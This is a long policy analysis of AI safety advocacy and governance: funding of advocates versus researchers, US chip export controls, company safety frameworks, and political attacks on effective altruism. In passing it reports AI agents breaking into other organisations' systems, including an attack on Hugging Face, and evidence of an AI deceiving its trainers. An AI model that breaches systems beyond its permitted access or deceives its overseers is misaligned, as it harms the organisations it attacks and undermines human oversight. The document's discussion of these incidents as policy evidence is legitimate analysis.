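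Segerie's growth rate can't be right for the whole period. He writes that the number of members who have spoken up rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40, doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate it would have doubled about seven times over about 40 months, so fewer than one member would have spoken up in early 2023. A rise from five to 40 is only three doublings, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe a recent surge.

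Segerie wants advocates to reach the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, along with their advisers and leading journalists. He estimates that most of these policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. One conversation wouldn't be enough, because people usually need to hear a message several times from independent sources. He therefore wants funders to stop rejecting groups for duplicating another group's work. This is plausible, though funders would still have to distinguish groups that usefully reinforce the message from those that add nothing.

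He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries about as hard to prevent one as it does now, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement to slow down. Greenblatt's earlier figure for the second case was 7%. These are one researcher's judgements about how much an agreement would help, and they don't cover the chance that another advocate would help bring one about.

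Segerie thinks the field should have one to three advocates per researcher, but he calls this a rough estimate and offers no calculation. He takes the current ratio from Green-Lowe, so the two essays aren't independent evidence of an imbalance. On Green-Lowe's numbers, reaching one advocate per researcher would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy or hiring about 147 new advocates. Reaching three advocates per researcher would mean moving about 138 researchers, more than two-thirds of the current total.

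For the smaller change, finding good advocates would be harder than finding the money. CAIP's restart budget implies a cost of about $180,000 a year per person for a staff of ten. At that rate, 147 advocates would cost around $26 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit many times that to AI this year, though it would have to find money that could be used for lobbying.

### Grassroots groups ask for money too

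Volunteer groups make a similar case for themselves. PauseAI argues that governments are more likely to control AI if a social movement demands it, and that no other organisation is building such a movement across continents. A commenter on its funding appeal pointed out that PauseAI had money only until October and asked whether it had told its volunteers. Its most ambitious published plan, which would pay for national chapters and a large media campaign, needs at least €1.2 million, roughly a tenth of what GovAI spent in 2025.

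The British branch has more to show than most. PauseAI UK says it proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP, and drafted some of the speeches. Such debates don't change the law, but for a group this small, getting politicians to read out words it wrote is an achievement. Its parent organisation could fund it only until the middle of 2026, and a commenter on its funding appeal put the gap at £25,000, about a fifth of what CAIP needed for one month's work.

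Nobody can yet say what such a sum buys. A volunteer commenting on PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* described emailing MPs. The volunteer said that the measures of success were vaguer than in an ordinary IT job and that the chapter was still setting up ways to track results. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, both builds a movement and lobbies, and the two need different measures of success.

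There may also be fewer willing activists than these groups hope. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay published this year, says that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington against superintelligence. It also claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has built coalitions, but this overlooks Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which worked with unions and child-safety groups against the moratorium.

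ControlAI's work in Canada is the most encouraging example. According to Segerie, one employee persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign ControlAI's statement and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. If so, ControlAI got a lot for one salary, although hearings are only an early step towards a law.

### Could more advocates do harm?

Failed advocacy can do more harm than failed research, which mostly wastes money. A clumsy campaign can lock in a bad rule or turn one party against the whole subject. Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, worries that governments will act too early and get stuck with the wrong approach. Segerie replies that the chance of an AI takeover is about even, so the danger of doing nothing is far greater. But a high risk doesn't make every law helpful, and a rule that increases the risk does more damage the more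 likely a catastrophe already is.

Segerie also replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. The claim about partisanship looks too pessimistic, since most Republican voters want to keep AI safety rules. Some agreement remains, and a careless campaign could destroy it. CAIP tried to limit this danger by building relationships with offices of both parties, which is a sensible minimum to ask of any group that lobbies Congress.

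Groups that advocate openly may also lose access to meetings where policy is discussed. Segerie feels this risk himself, because CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly by looking like a serious institution. He answers that a mature field has some groups that work inside institutions and others that press from outside. This is a good reason to fund separate advocacy groups but a weaker one to turn existing researchers into advocates, since the EU chose independent experts to lead the drafting of its code and might not have chosen campaigners.

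Green-Lowe thinks a low profile doesn't help anyway, because politicians who believe a group is an ordinary national security think tank have no special reason to consult it in an AI emergency, and those who realise it isn't one won't trust it. RAND is a counterexample to at least the first point, since it is a mainstream institution and seems to have had some influence on President Biden's executive order on AI.

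### Advocates need something to ask for

The researcher Richard Ngo warns that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by inspiring people to start new AI companies. One of Green-Lowe's readers thought the field had already missed a chance because it lacked concrete proposals. In this reader's view, advances in AI created a great deal of political will in 2023 without any effort from safety advocates, and the best the advocates could do with it was propose a six-month pause.

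Segerie replies that there are now plenty of clear demands, such as enforcing the EU's code. This is much truer than it was in 2023. But older papers could not have replaced LawAI's overnight analysis of the moratorium compromise, which advocacy groups delivered, so this example supports funding both researchers and advocates.

Segerie would still fund some research, including studies of what persuades officials, experiments that demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and work that turns general duties into specific requirements for companies. A professional advocate who commented on his essay agreed, and added that corporate lobbyists use large amounts of data on what different audiences think. So some of the best spending on advocacy would go to people whom Green-Lowe may have counted as researchers.

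The objection Segerie takes most seriously is that advocates could simply wait for an accident to have the effect they want. He doubted in early July that any accident would be clear enough. Many researchers had expected that evidence of an AI deceiving its trainers would halt development. Within days of Anthropic publishing such evidence, experts were arguing about whether it counted.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, and Congress became much more interested in binding rules. So Segerie was probably too pessimistic about how policymakers respond to accidents when he claimed they would stay unconcerned unless advocates reached them first. His advice to build relationships before an accident still makes sense.

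### Training people instead

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that many people about to join research organisations such as GovAI and RAND would do more good by starting or working at groups that train and recruit others. One trainer can produce several researchers or advocates. Her evidence includes surveys and testimonials, which may overstate the programmes' effect, since people who enjoyed a course tend to credit it with their careers. Coefficient Giving also funds this kind of work.

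Segerie, who founded a training programme, mostly agrees and wants advocacy added to the list of undervalued work. The choice between training and lobbying depends heavily on how much time is left. To use invented numbers, suppose a good advocate stops lobbying and instead trains two new advocates a year, who start work the year after and wouldn't have become advocates otherwise. The field loses one year of advocacy in the first year, gets it back in the second, and is three years of advocacy ahead by the end of the third. If Congress makes its main decisions next year, the training will have come too late.

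Existing programmes may also train the wrong people. In 2025 Green-Lowe's former colleague counted more than ten programmes for AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. Horizon places people in Congress, but they serve their host offices rather than lobby. A donor who accepts both Bergal's argument and Segerie's could pay for a first course in lobbying and, if it had more qualified applicants than places, choose among them by lottery. Comparing the jobs held a year later by those the lottery admitted and those it turned away would show whether the course had produced any advocates.

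## Can winning a policy make things worse?

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser listed what he saw as the most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI: the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice, company safety frameworks, export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and some technical research. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. He thought public argument was a small part of the work but might also be necessary, because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

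Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that together, these efforts probably did more harm than good, though he wasn't at all confident. He thought the export controls were helping to drive an arms race between the United States and China. He considered the company frameworks largely ineffectual and believed they had delayed regulation that didn't rely on companies supervising themselves. He called the EU's AI Act very bad overall but found it harder to judge safety groups' help in drafting it. He thought President Biden's executive order was probably a mistake too.

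Habryka suspected that secrecy had caused much of the harm. People who work in private often can't discuss their real motives, so they tie their fear of extinction to whatever officials already care about. The policy can backfire when a new government with different priorities takes over.

Both men assume that these people influenced the policies, which is hard to establish for work done out of public view. *The invisible side of AI governance*, an essay defending such work, credits some policy wins partly to CeSIA, the French think tank. A commenter who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused them, and thought the essay underestimated the harm that inexperienced people can do in politics. Critics who blame a group for a bad law face the same difficulty as supporters who credit it with a good one.

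### Who brought about the chip controls?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes both technical limits on the chips and restrictions on particular Chinese buyers. The controls needed help from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies make many of the world's chips and chipmaking machines.

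CSET, the Georgetown University think tank, probably deserves some of the credit or blame for the chip restrictions. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and its researchers soon argued that chipmaking machines were a weak point in China's supply chain. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, and two of its fellows, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, then took jobs in Biden's White House. Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

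In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a former Commerce official recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while his department preferred a more tailored approach. Several former officials said Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to making the strategy happen. This is fairly strong evidence by the standards of this field, because it comes from colleagues and concerns a real dispute inside the government.

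The United States would probably have tightened its controls eventually. President Trump's first administration had already cut Huawei off from many American suppliers and pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. But public excitement about AI can't explain the timing, since ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks after the October rule. Buchanan also said in a December 2024 conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024) that the Biden administration had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. CSET's alumni probably made the controls earlier and broader than they would otherwise have been.

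Donors can claim only part of the credit for this. They funded the think tank where these people developed their ideas, but experienced national security experts might have got the same White House jobs without it. The controls also changed after their designers had finished working on them.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines sold to China | Tighter |
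| October 2023 | A new performance test, to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to pass the first one | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips use, and on more machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip sales to most of the world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the diffusion rule before companies have to comply | Looser |
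| July 2025 | The administration lets Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had blocked in April | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200, roughly six times as powerful | Looser |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add chip tracking to the defence bill | Tighter, if it passes |

The H20 decision angered many security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term. They called it "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary (Phenomenal World, 2025). When the administration asked the public for advice on AI that March, no big technology company dared to propose selling leading American chips to China. So a policy that looked like settled consensus lasted only a few more months.

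### Did the controls slow China or start a race?

Chinese companies do seem to be short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. In *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, McGuire forecast in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so he has some stake in the export controls having worked.

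DeepSeek is also the best evidence for the other side. In late 2024 it released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips just enough to satisfy the first version of the rule. Officials took a year to close this loophole, and smugglers have supplied many more chips since. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, but the controls can still delay it.

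Some evidence also supports Habryka's charge. China announced a third national chip fund in 2024, worth about $47 billion, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine that the Dutch had refused to sell them. A government that can buy chips freely has less reason to pay to develop its own chip industry. But China had already set targets for making its own chips in 2015, and in 2017 it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American sanctions on Huawei also came three years before the October rule. The controls probably made the Chinese government try harder to build a chip industry it already wanted.

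Whether the delay reduces existential risk depends on what American companies do with it. A company whose rival is two years behind could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead, or it could use that time to build a more dangerous one. Wired-Gov says the policy is meant to give the United States more time to advance its own AI. Officials who adopted the controls mostly wanted to keep a military and economic lead. The rules don't require American developers to use that lead for safety, and the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems this year were American.

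People who worry about existential risk therefore disagree about export controls. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* notes that some strategists want to use them to reduce China's access to computing power, while others want to remove them. Forum user alesziegler found the usual case against selling H200 chips to China so unconvincing that he asked in *alesziegler's quick takes* what he was missing.

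An example with invented numbers shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose there is a 20% chance that American companies would use a longer lead for safety work, and that this would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. On average the controls would then reduce the risk by 1 point (0.2 × 5). Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the controls destroy an agreement with China that would have cut the risk by 10 points. On average this would add 1 point to the risk (0.1 × 10), cancelling the benefit. Nobody knows the real values of these four figures well enough to say which effect is larger.

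Export controls look better if they lead to limits on AI. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous training runs would have to know who owned the chips, and the controls provide the United States with officials, records and possibly tracking devices that would help with this. The American lead could also help in negotiations, since China would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to lose an unlimited race. But both benefits require an American president who wants limits. A donor who thinks that's unlikely should count the controls as a small gain at most, and possibly as a harm.

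### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a set of conditional promises. For example, a company might promise to protect a model better against theft and put stronger filters on what users can ask if the model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In the strictest versions, the company also promises to stop until those safeguards are ready.

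METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the idea in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Non-profits deserve a lot of credit, because few people outside the field were proposing the idea.

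The frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it switched on the stronger safeguards its framework required. Anthropic might have added some of them anyway, but under the framework staff had to decide in advance which safeguards they would need.

Critics object mainly to what the field did not do in the meantime. In an online exchange, a critic who had assessed grant applications from METR and a similar organisation argued that people should have spent 2024 and 2025 asking governments for direct restraints, such as legal liability for harm, a halt to new data centres, compulsory audits, or taxes on chips. He judged a policy mainly by how much it slows AI progress now. The frameworks were supposed to lead to laws under which a test of a model's abilities could trigger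 a legal duty, but as far as he knew, nobody had worked out how to do this. Lawmakers had mostly used computing-power thresholds instead.

A defender of the frameworks replied that attempts to slow AI had made little progress anywhere. Testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards, he argued, had changed companies' behaviour and shaped California's SB 53 and the EU's code. He also thought the comparison was unfair because it set one narrow proposal against every form of direct regulation. The critic had claimed that most serious AI safety work was about the frameworks, but when the defender challenged this, the critic lowered his estimate to perhaps 15 to 20% of the work at Anthropic. The frameworks may still have taken up a lot of talented people's time, but far less than the critic first suggested.

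The defender is right that the frameworks made it easier to legislate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, which would have seemed a strange demand before any company had written one. The critic can reply that this made the law weak, because legislators relied on the companies' own plans without setting a minimum standard.

There is less evidence that the frameworks delayed stricter rules. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, five months after Anthropic published the first framework. Legislators passed the bill even though several companies already had frameworks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it covered the wrong models, not that companies were already behaving well. The frameworks may have helped lobbyists in private, but without them, lobbyists could still have pointed to the voluntary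 promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten framework, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is what the example of the two companies in the second section would predict. A promise to stop becomes much harder to keep once a company gets close to the threshold and its rivals haven't stopped. If the company best known for its concern about safety couldn't keep its promise, nobody should expect the others to keep theirs.

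State law doesn't prevent this, because SB 53 lets a company change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When a law relies on company frameworks, a company can therefore weaken its own obligations as far as it is willing to defend in public.

The episode only partly supports the critics. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some testing and releases later in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A company that had dropped its pledge still paused when something went visibly wrong, which suggests that the pledge had mattered less in either direction than people thought. On balance the frameworks look mildly useful, because they led companies to test their models and gave legislators a first draft, but people who saw them as a substitute for law were mistaken.

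### Do warnings persuade governments to race?

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who is sceptical that superintelligence is coming soon, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that a government won't leave a technology alone if it believes the technology will decide the future. He says the United States has developed every such technology of the past hundred years for military use. If safety groups convince officials that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he expects the same researchers to go on building it in military laboratories.

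His best evidence concerns companies rather than governments. The investor Peter Thiel met DeepMind's founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which warned about superintelligence. Thiel became the company's first investor, and Jaan Tallinn, now a major donor to AI safety, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, citing concern about safety.

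This was foreseeable. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leading figures why they thought their awareness campaign would help, given that it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and agreed that the campaign might make things worse, but neither explained why the benefits would be larger.

Defenders usually reply that someone would have built these systems anyway. The methods behind today's models came largely from university and company researchers who had no interest in extinction risk, and Google was already investing heavily in AI before it bought DeepMind in 2014. If safety advocates are responsible for the companies, they should also get credit for founders who at least worry about the danger. Still, it's hard to believe that three of the leading developers would have started when they did and grown as fast without this community's money and ideas. The early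 warnings plausibly sped up AI, though nobody can estimate by how much.

This charge weighs heavily on the movement but less on today's AI governance organisations, most of which didn't exist when DeepMind and OpenAI began. Their work could repeat the mistake only if governments react as entrepreneurs did. In November 2024 an official commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. That fits Landau-Taylor's prediction well. But the commission's job is to find threats from China, and one of its members advised the defence software company Palantir, so it hardly needed a safety group to suggest the idea. President Trump's claim that AI will not take over suggests he isn't acting on warnings about loss of control either.

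A government that understands a technology's power may still decide that it is better off without it, and biological weapons are the clearest example. The United States began developing them in 1943, but President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, partly because he didn't want to show other countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, so the example is hardly reassuring. Britain heard the warnings about AI early and from many sides, and responded by setting up an institute to test models built by others.

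What governments are told about AI probably matters a great deal. Telling a government that AI will decide who rules the world gives it a reason to hurry, while telling it that nobody knows how to control AI, including whoever builds it first, gives it a reason to stop. A group that lobbies for chip controls by warning that China might win sends the first message, whatever its staff believe. On this point, Landau-Taylor's argument supports Habryka's complaint about hidden motives.

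Landau-Taylor also denies that delay helps. He thinks American institutions have become less competent, so the government might handle a crisis worse in 2032 than in 2027. This argument would count against every policy meant to buy time, but it rests on impressions of past presidents. It also leaves out technical research, which can advance during a delay even if the government does not improve.

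### Alarm without a demand

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, uses the word "pessimization" for a movement that brings about the opposite of what it wants. This can happen when a group convinces people that something enormous is coming but doesn't say what they should do. Ambitious people then decide for themselves, and many conclude that the safest course is to build the technology first and do it responsibly.

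The founding of OpenAI fits this well. Musk and Sutskever signed the 2015 letter supporting more research on making AI beneficial, and a founder could easily believe that starting a laboratory was a way to do that research. If the same people had instead argued at that conference for licences to train large models, he would at least have known that they opposed what he was doing.

Elon Musk's example makes a concrete demand look less protective. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, having registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The letter was very clear, but it didn't stop one of its best-known signatories from doing the reverse.

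Vague warnings don't always backfire. The 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence that made no specific request. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute five months later, and there is little sign that the statement drew anyone new into the industry. Investors had already learned from ChatGPT that AI could make money, so the statement gave them little new information.

For the same reason, this danger has probably become smaller. A new competitor now needs billions of dollars, and the people who might provide them already know about superintelligence. Adding a company also matters less when there are already several than when it would end a monopoly. Ngo's warning is most useful as advice about timing. A campaign should have a bill ready when it gets politicians' attention, because they will otherwise take one from somebody else.

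Warnings can also lose credibility. Anton Leicht argued in Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* that policy groups usually hedge their claims, but officials remember the dire scenario and forget the hedge. When the scenario doesn't happen, they may disbelieve the next warning, even if the evidence for it is much better. His example was AI that helps make pathogens, an attractive scenario to cite because it made the danger seem real. Lost credibility looked like a serious problem in December 2024. Congress has become more willing to listen since the accidents of summer 2026, so earlier warnings don't seem to have done lasting damage, though they might have if a long quiet period had followed.

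### Rules that are hard to undo

Dean Ball, who Statecraft says was the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that legislators who write rules before anyone understands a technology will probably aim them at the wrong thing. Companies then hire compliance staff, auditors build businesses around the rules, and an agency defends its powers, all of which make the mistake much harder to correct.

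The computing thresholds illustrate the first step. In 2023, when GovAI's paper and Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations, a model's abilities depended mostly on how much computing its developer had used to train it. Within about a year, OpenAI had shown that a model could do much better on hard problems if it spent more computing on each answer. A threshold based on training alone doesn't account for that improvement. Yet the same number appears in the laws of California and New York, and in bills before Congress.

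The second step has happened less often. American AI policy has so far been easier to undo than to make. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day and dropped the diffusion rule within four months of taking office. But most of those policies were made without Congress, and a law would last longer. A federal law that overrides the states could be especially hard to correct, so groups that fear weak rules have as much reason to worry about lock-in as groups that fear strict ones. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have set no standards for evaluators and stopped the Commerce Department from adding any later.

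Early rules can also prove useful in ways nobody planned. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. The article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", so LawAI doesn't seem sure that the Act guarantees such reports, but the European regulator had an office ready to receive this one. This is slight evidence against Habryka's view that the Act is very bad overall, though one report doesn't make up for the costs that European companies complain about.

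A related fear is that safety rules will give too much power to whoever holds office. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects national security agencies to take much more control over frontier AI regardless of what anyone says. If people trust this process blindly, he thinks, the most capable systems could end up with intelligence services or capricious political appointees, who could use them to entrench their own power. A government that can halt a dangerous model in an emergency could also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Permanent rule by a small group would be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy most of humanity's prospects, even if it killed no one.

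Supporters of regulation can reduce this danger by dividing the powers. Courts can review orders, several officials can share the right to request them, and Congress can require the government to publish its reasons. Each safeguard also slows the government's response to a model that really is dangerous. No design seems to avoid both problems, so a group that proposes emergency powers should say which one worries it more.

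*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the government avoids heavy regulation for now but builds up its capacity to understand AI and to act if it has to. The paper claims that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting seem to fit that description, and if they turn out badly, Congress could repeal them with little harm done.

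The proposal works only if the government keeps its capacity and uses it well. The federal testing centre has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its research, although nobody repealed anything. If dangerous systems arrive before the government is ready, a country that has only prepared to regulate will have no rules. The compromise therefore looks better to people who expect those systems later.

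### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics outside the AI safety community often object instead that warnings about extinction take attention and money from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and bad working conditions. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the two concerns compete because some people who worry about extinction multiply even a 1% chance of it by the number of people who might ever live. The result is so large that anyone who accepts the calculation will always put extinction ahead of present harms.

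This is a fair objection to that style of reasoning, but many people who fear extinction don't rely on that reasoning. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone alive within 20 years can give future generations no weight and still call this risk the most urgent problem. Müller and Spielkamp's deeper disagreement with such a person is about how likely the catastrophe is.

An analysis from late 2023 used Google searches to estimate whether public interest in existential risk, which had jumped that spring, distracted from other AI topics. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the extinction side, so he had reason to hope he would find no distraction. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic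 Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Funding for work on AI's present harms didn't seem to disappear either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. Biden's executive order covered discrimination and jobs at length. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI summit that November concerned dangers related to extinction.

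The search results depend on strong assumptions about what else drives people's interest, as the author admits, and the data end only months after interest in extinction jumped. Grants rose, but they might have risen faster without the talk of extinction. The analysis makes a large, immediate distraction unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller or slower one.

Even a real distraction wouldn't directly make extinction more likely. It would leave people whom AI is harming now worse off, which a donor might reasonably care about for its own sake. Müller and Spielkamp do suggest an indirect route, in which human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. They acknowledge that their claim about neglected risks of this kind needs more empirical research. If they are right, groups that protect democratic institutions also reduce existential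 risk, and a donor who wants to do that needn't choose between the two camps.

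## Have hidden influence and concentrated money provoked a backlash?

Critics of AI governance organisations have increasingly attacked the people who fund them rather than the policies they propose. Most of their money comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism, so a story about one donor can embarrass dozens of groups.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, people who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) extended the charge to the whole movement, describing a "small army" of effective altruists "dominating" Washington's approach to AI.

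The claims about the money have held up. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Moskovitz's foundation gave it another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. "Dominating" was an exaggeration, because Congress passed no law on advanced AI and much of President Biden's executive order was about other matters.

The fellows' effect on policy is harder to show. Horizon's own profiles mention two who worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. This is evidence that fellows had contact with policymakers, but not that they influenced them, and Banks has his own reasons for wanting to restrict China.

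Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest because it let the AI industry insert staff into Congress. He is right that an outside body with views on AI policy was paying people who might help to write it. But most of the known funding came from a foundation that also pays for campaigns to regulate the industry. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for their opinions, and lets the host office direct their work. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a programme that ignores applicants' opinions may still attract people who share its founders' worries.

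### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to frighten them. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who is now in prison for fraud. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

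She is right that a few people supply most of the money. If anything, her total of $1 billion is now too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit that much to AI this year. But the total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so Sacks was wrong to treat it as a publicity budget. Shared funding also doesn't show that the groups act together. Habryka and Muehlhauser both belong to this community, but they disagree about whether its main achievements did any good.

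As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same figures appear in an Ipsos survey that put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. The Dutch were at least as sceptical as Americans, even though these donors have spent far less on persuading people in the Netherlands. The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

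Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Sacks has also accused the groups of "regulatory capture", meaning they want rules to protect established companies from competitors. The main laws these groups have won don't fit that accusation well. For example, most of the duties in California's SB 53 don't apply to start-ups.

Sacks had possible conflicts of interest too. His venture firm holds stakes in many AI companies, and government ethics officials made it sell only some of them. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that other administration officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation. He may still be right about the donors, but his own interests deserve the same scrutiny he gave theirs.

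### A letter about foreign money

On 21 July 2026, six Republican members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups trying to influence AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) mainly concerns opposition to data centres. It relies heavily on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute about Chinese and Russian state media and about Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds left-wing groups in the United States.

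The letter names no effective altruist donor and no AI safety group. It criticises Chinese and Russian outlets for opposing American export controls, which many safety groups support. Anyone who cites it as an official accusation against the groups in this report is misreading it.

However, the members made a broad request, asking whether any organisation that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. The registration law isn't limited to hostile governments, so a British non-profit that directs lobbying in Washington might have to show that it is exempt. There is no public sign that the department has pursued any AI safety group as a result.

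### The memo on effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. On 24 September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed a memo circulating in the White House that claimed the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline".

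People have since given the memo more authority than it had. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called it "a White House memo" in November, but Curi and Caputo reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo shows how some of the president's allies think, but it isn't a statement of policy.

Its author accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, and hypothetical future people before the living. The first charge is partly true, since the movement deliberately gives money where it saves the most lives, usually abroad. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired the movement, defends this record in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He cites an estimate by GiveWell, which recommends charities, that donations to its choices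 will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the charge about shrimp, but it won't satisfy voters who want charity to help people in their own country first.

The other charges are weaker. People can fear extinction without giving any weight to future generations, because it would kill living Americans too. The movement didn't invent this fear, since Alan Turing was writing about it in the 1950s. "Pipeline" is a fair description of the training programmes, which supply many of the field's staff, but it doesn't explain public concern well.

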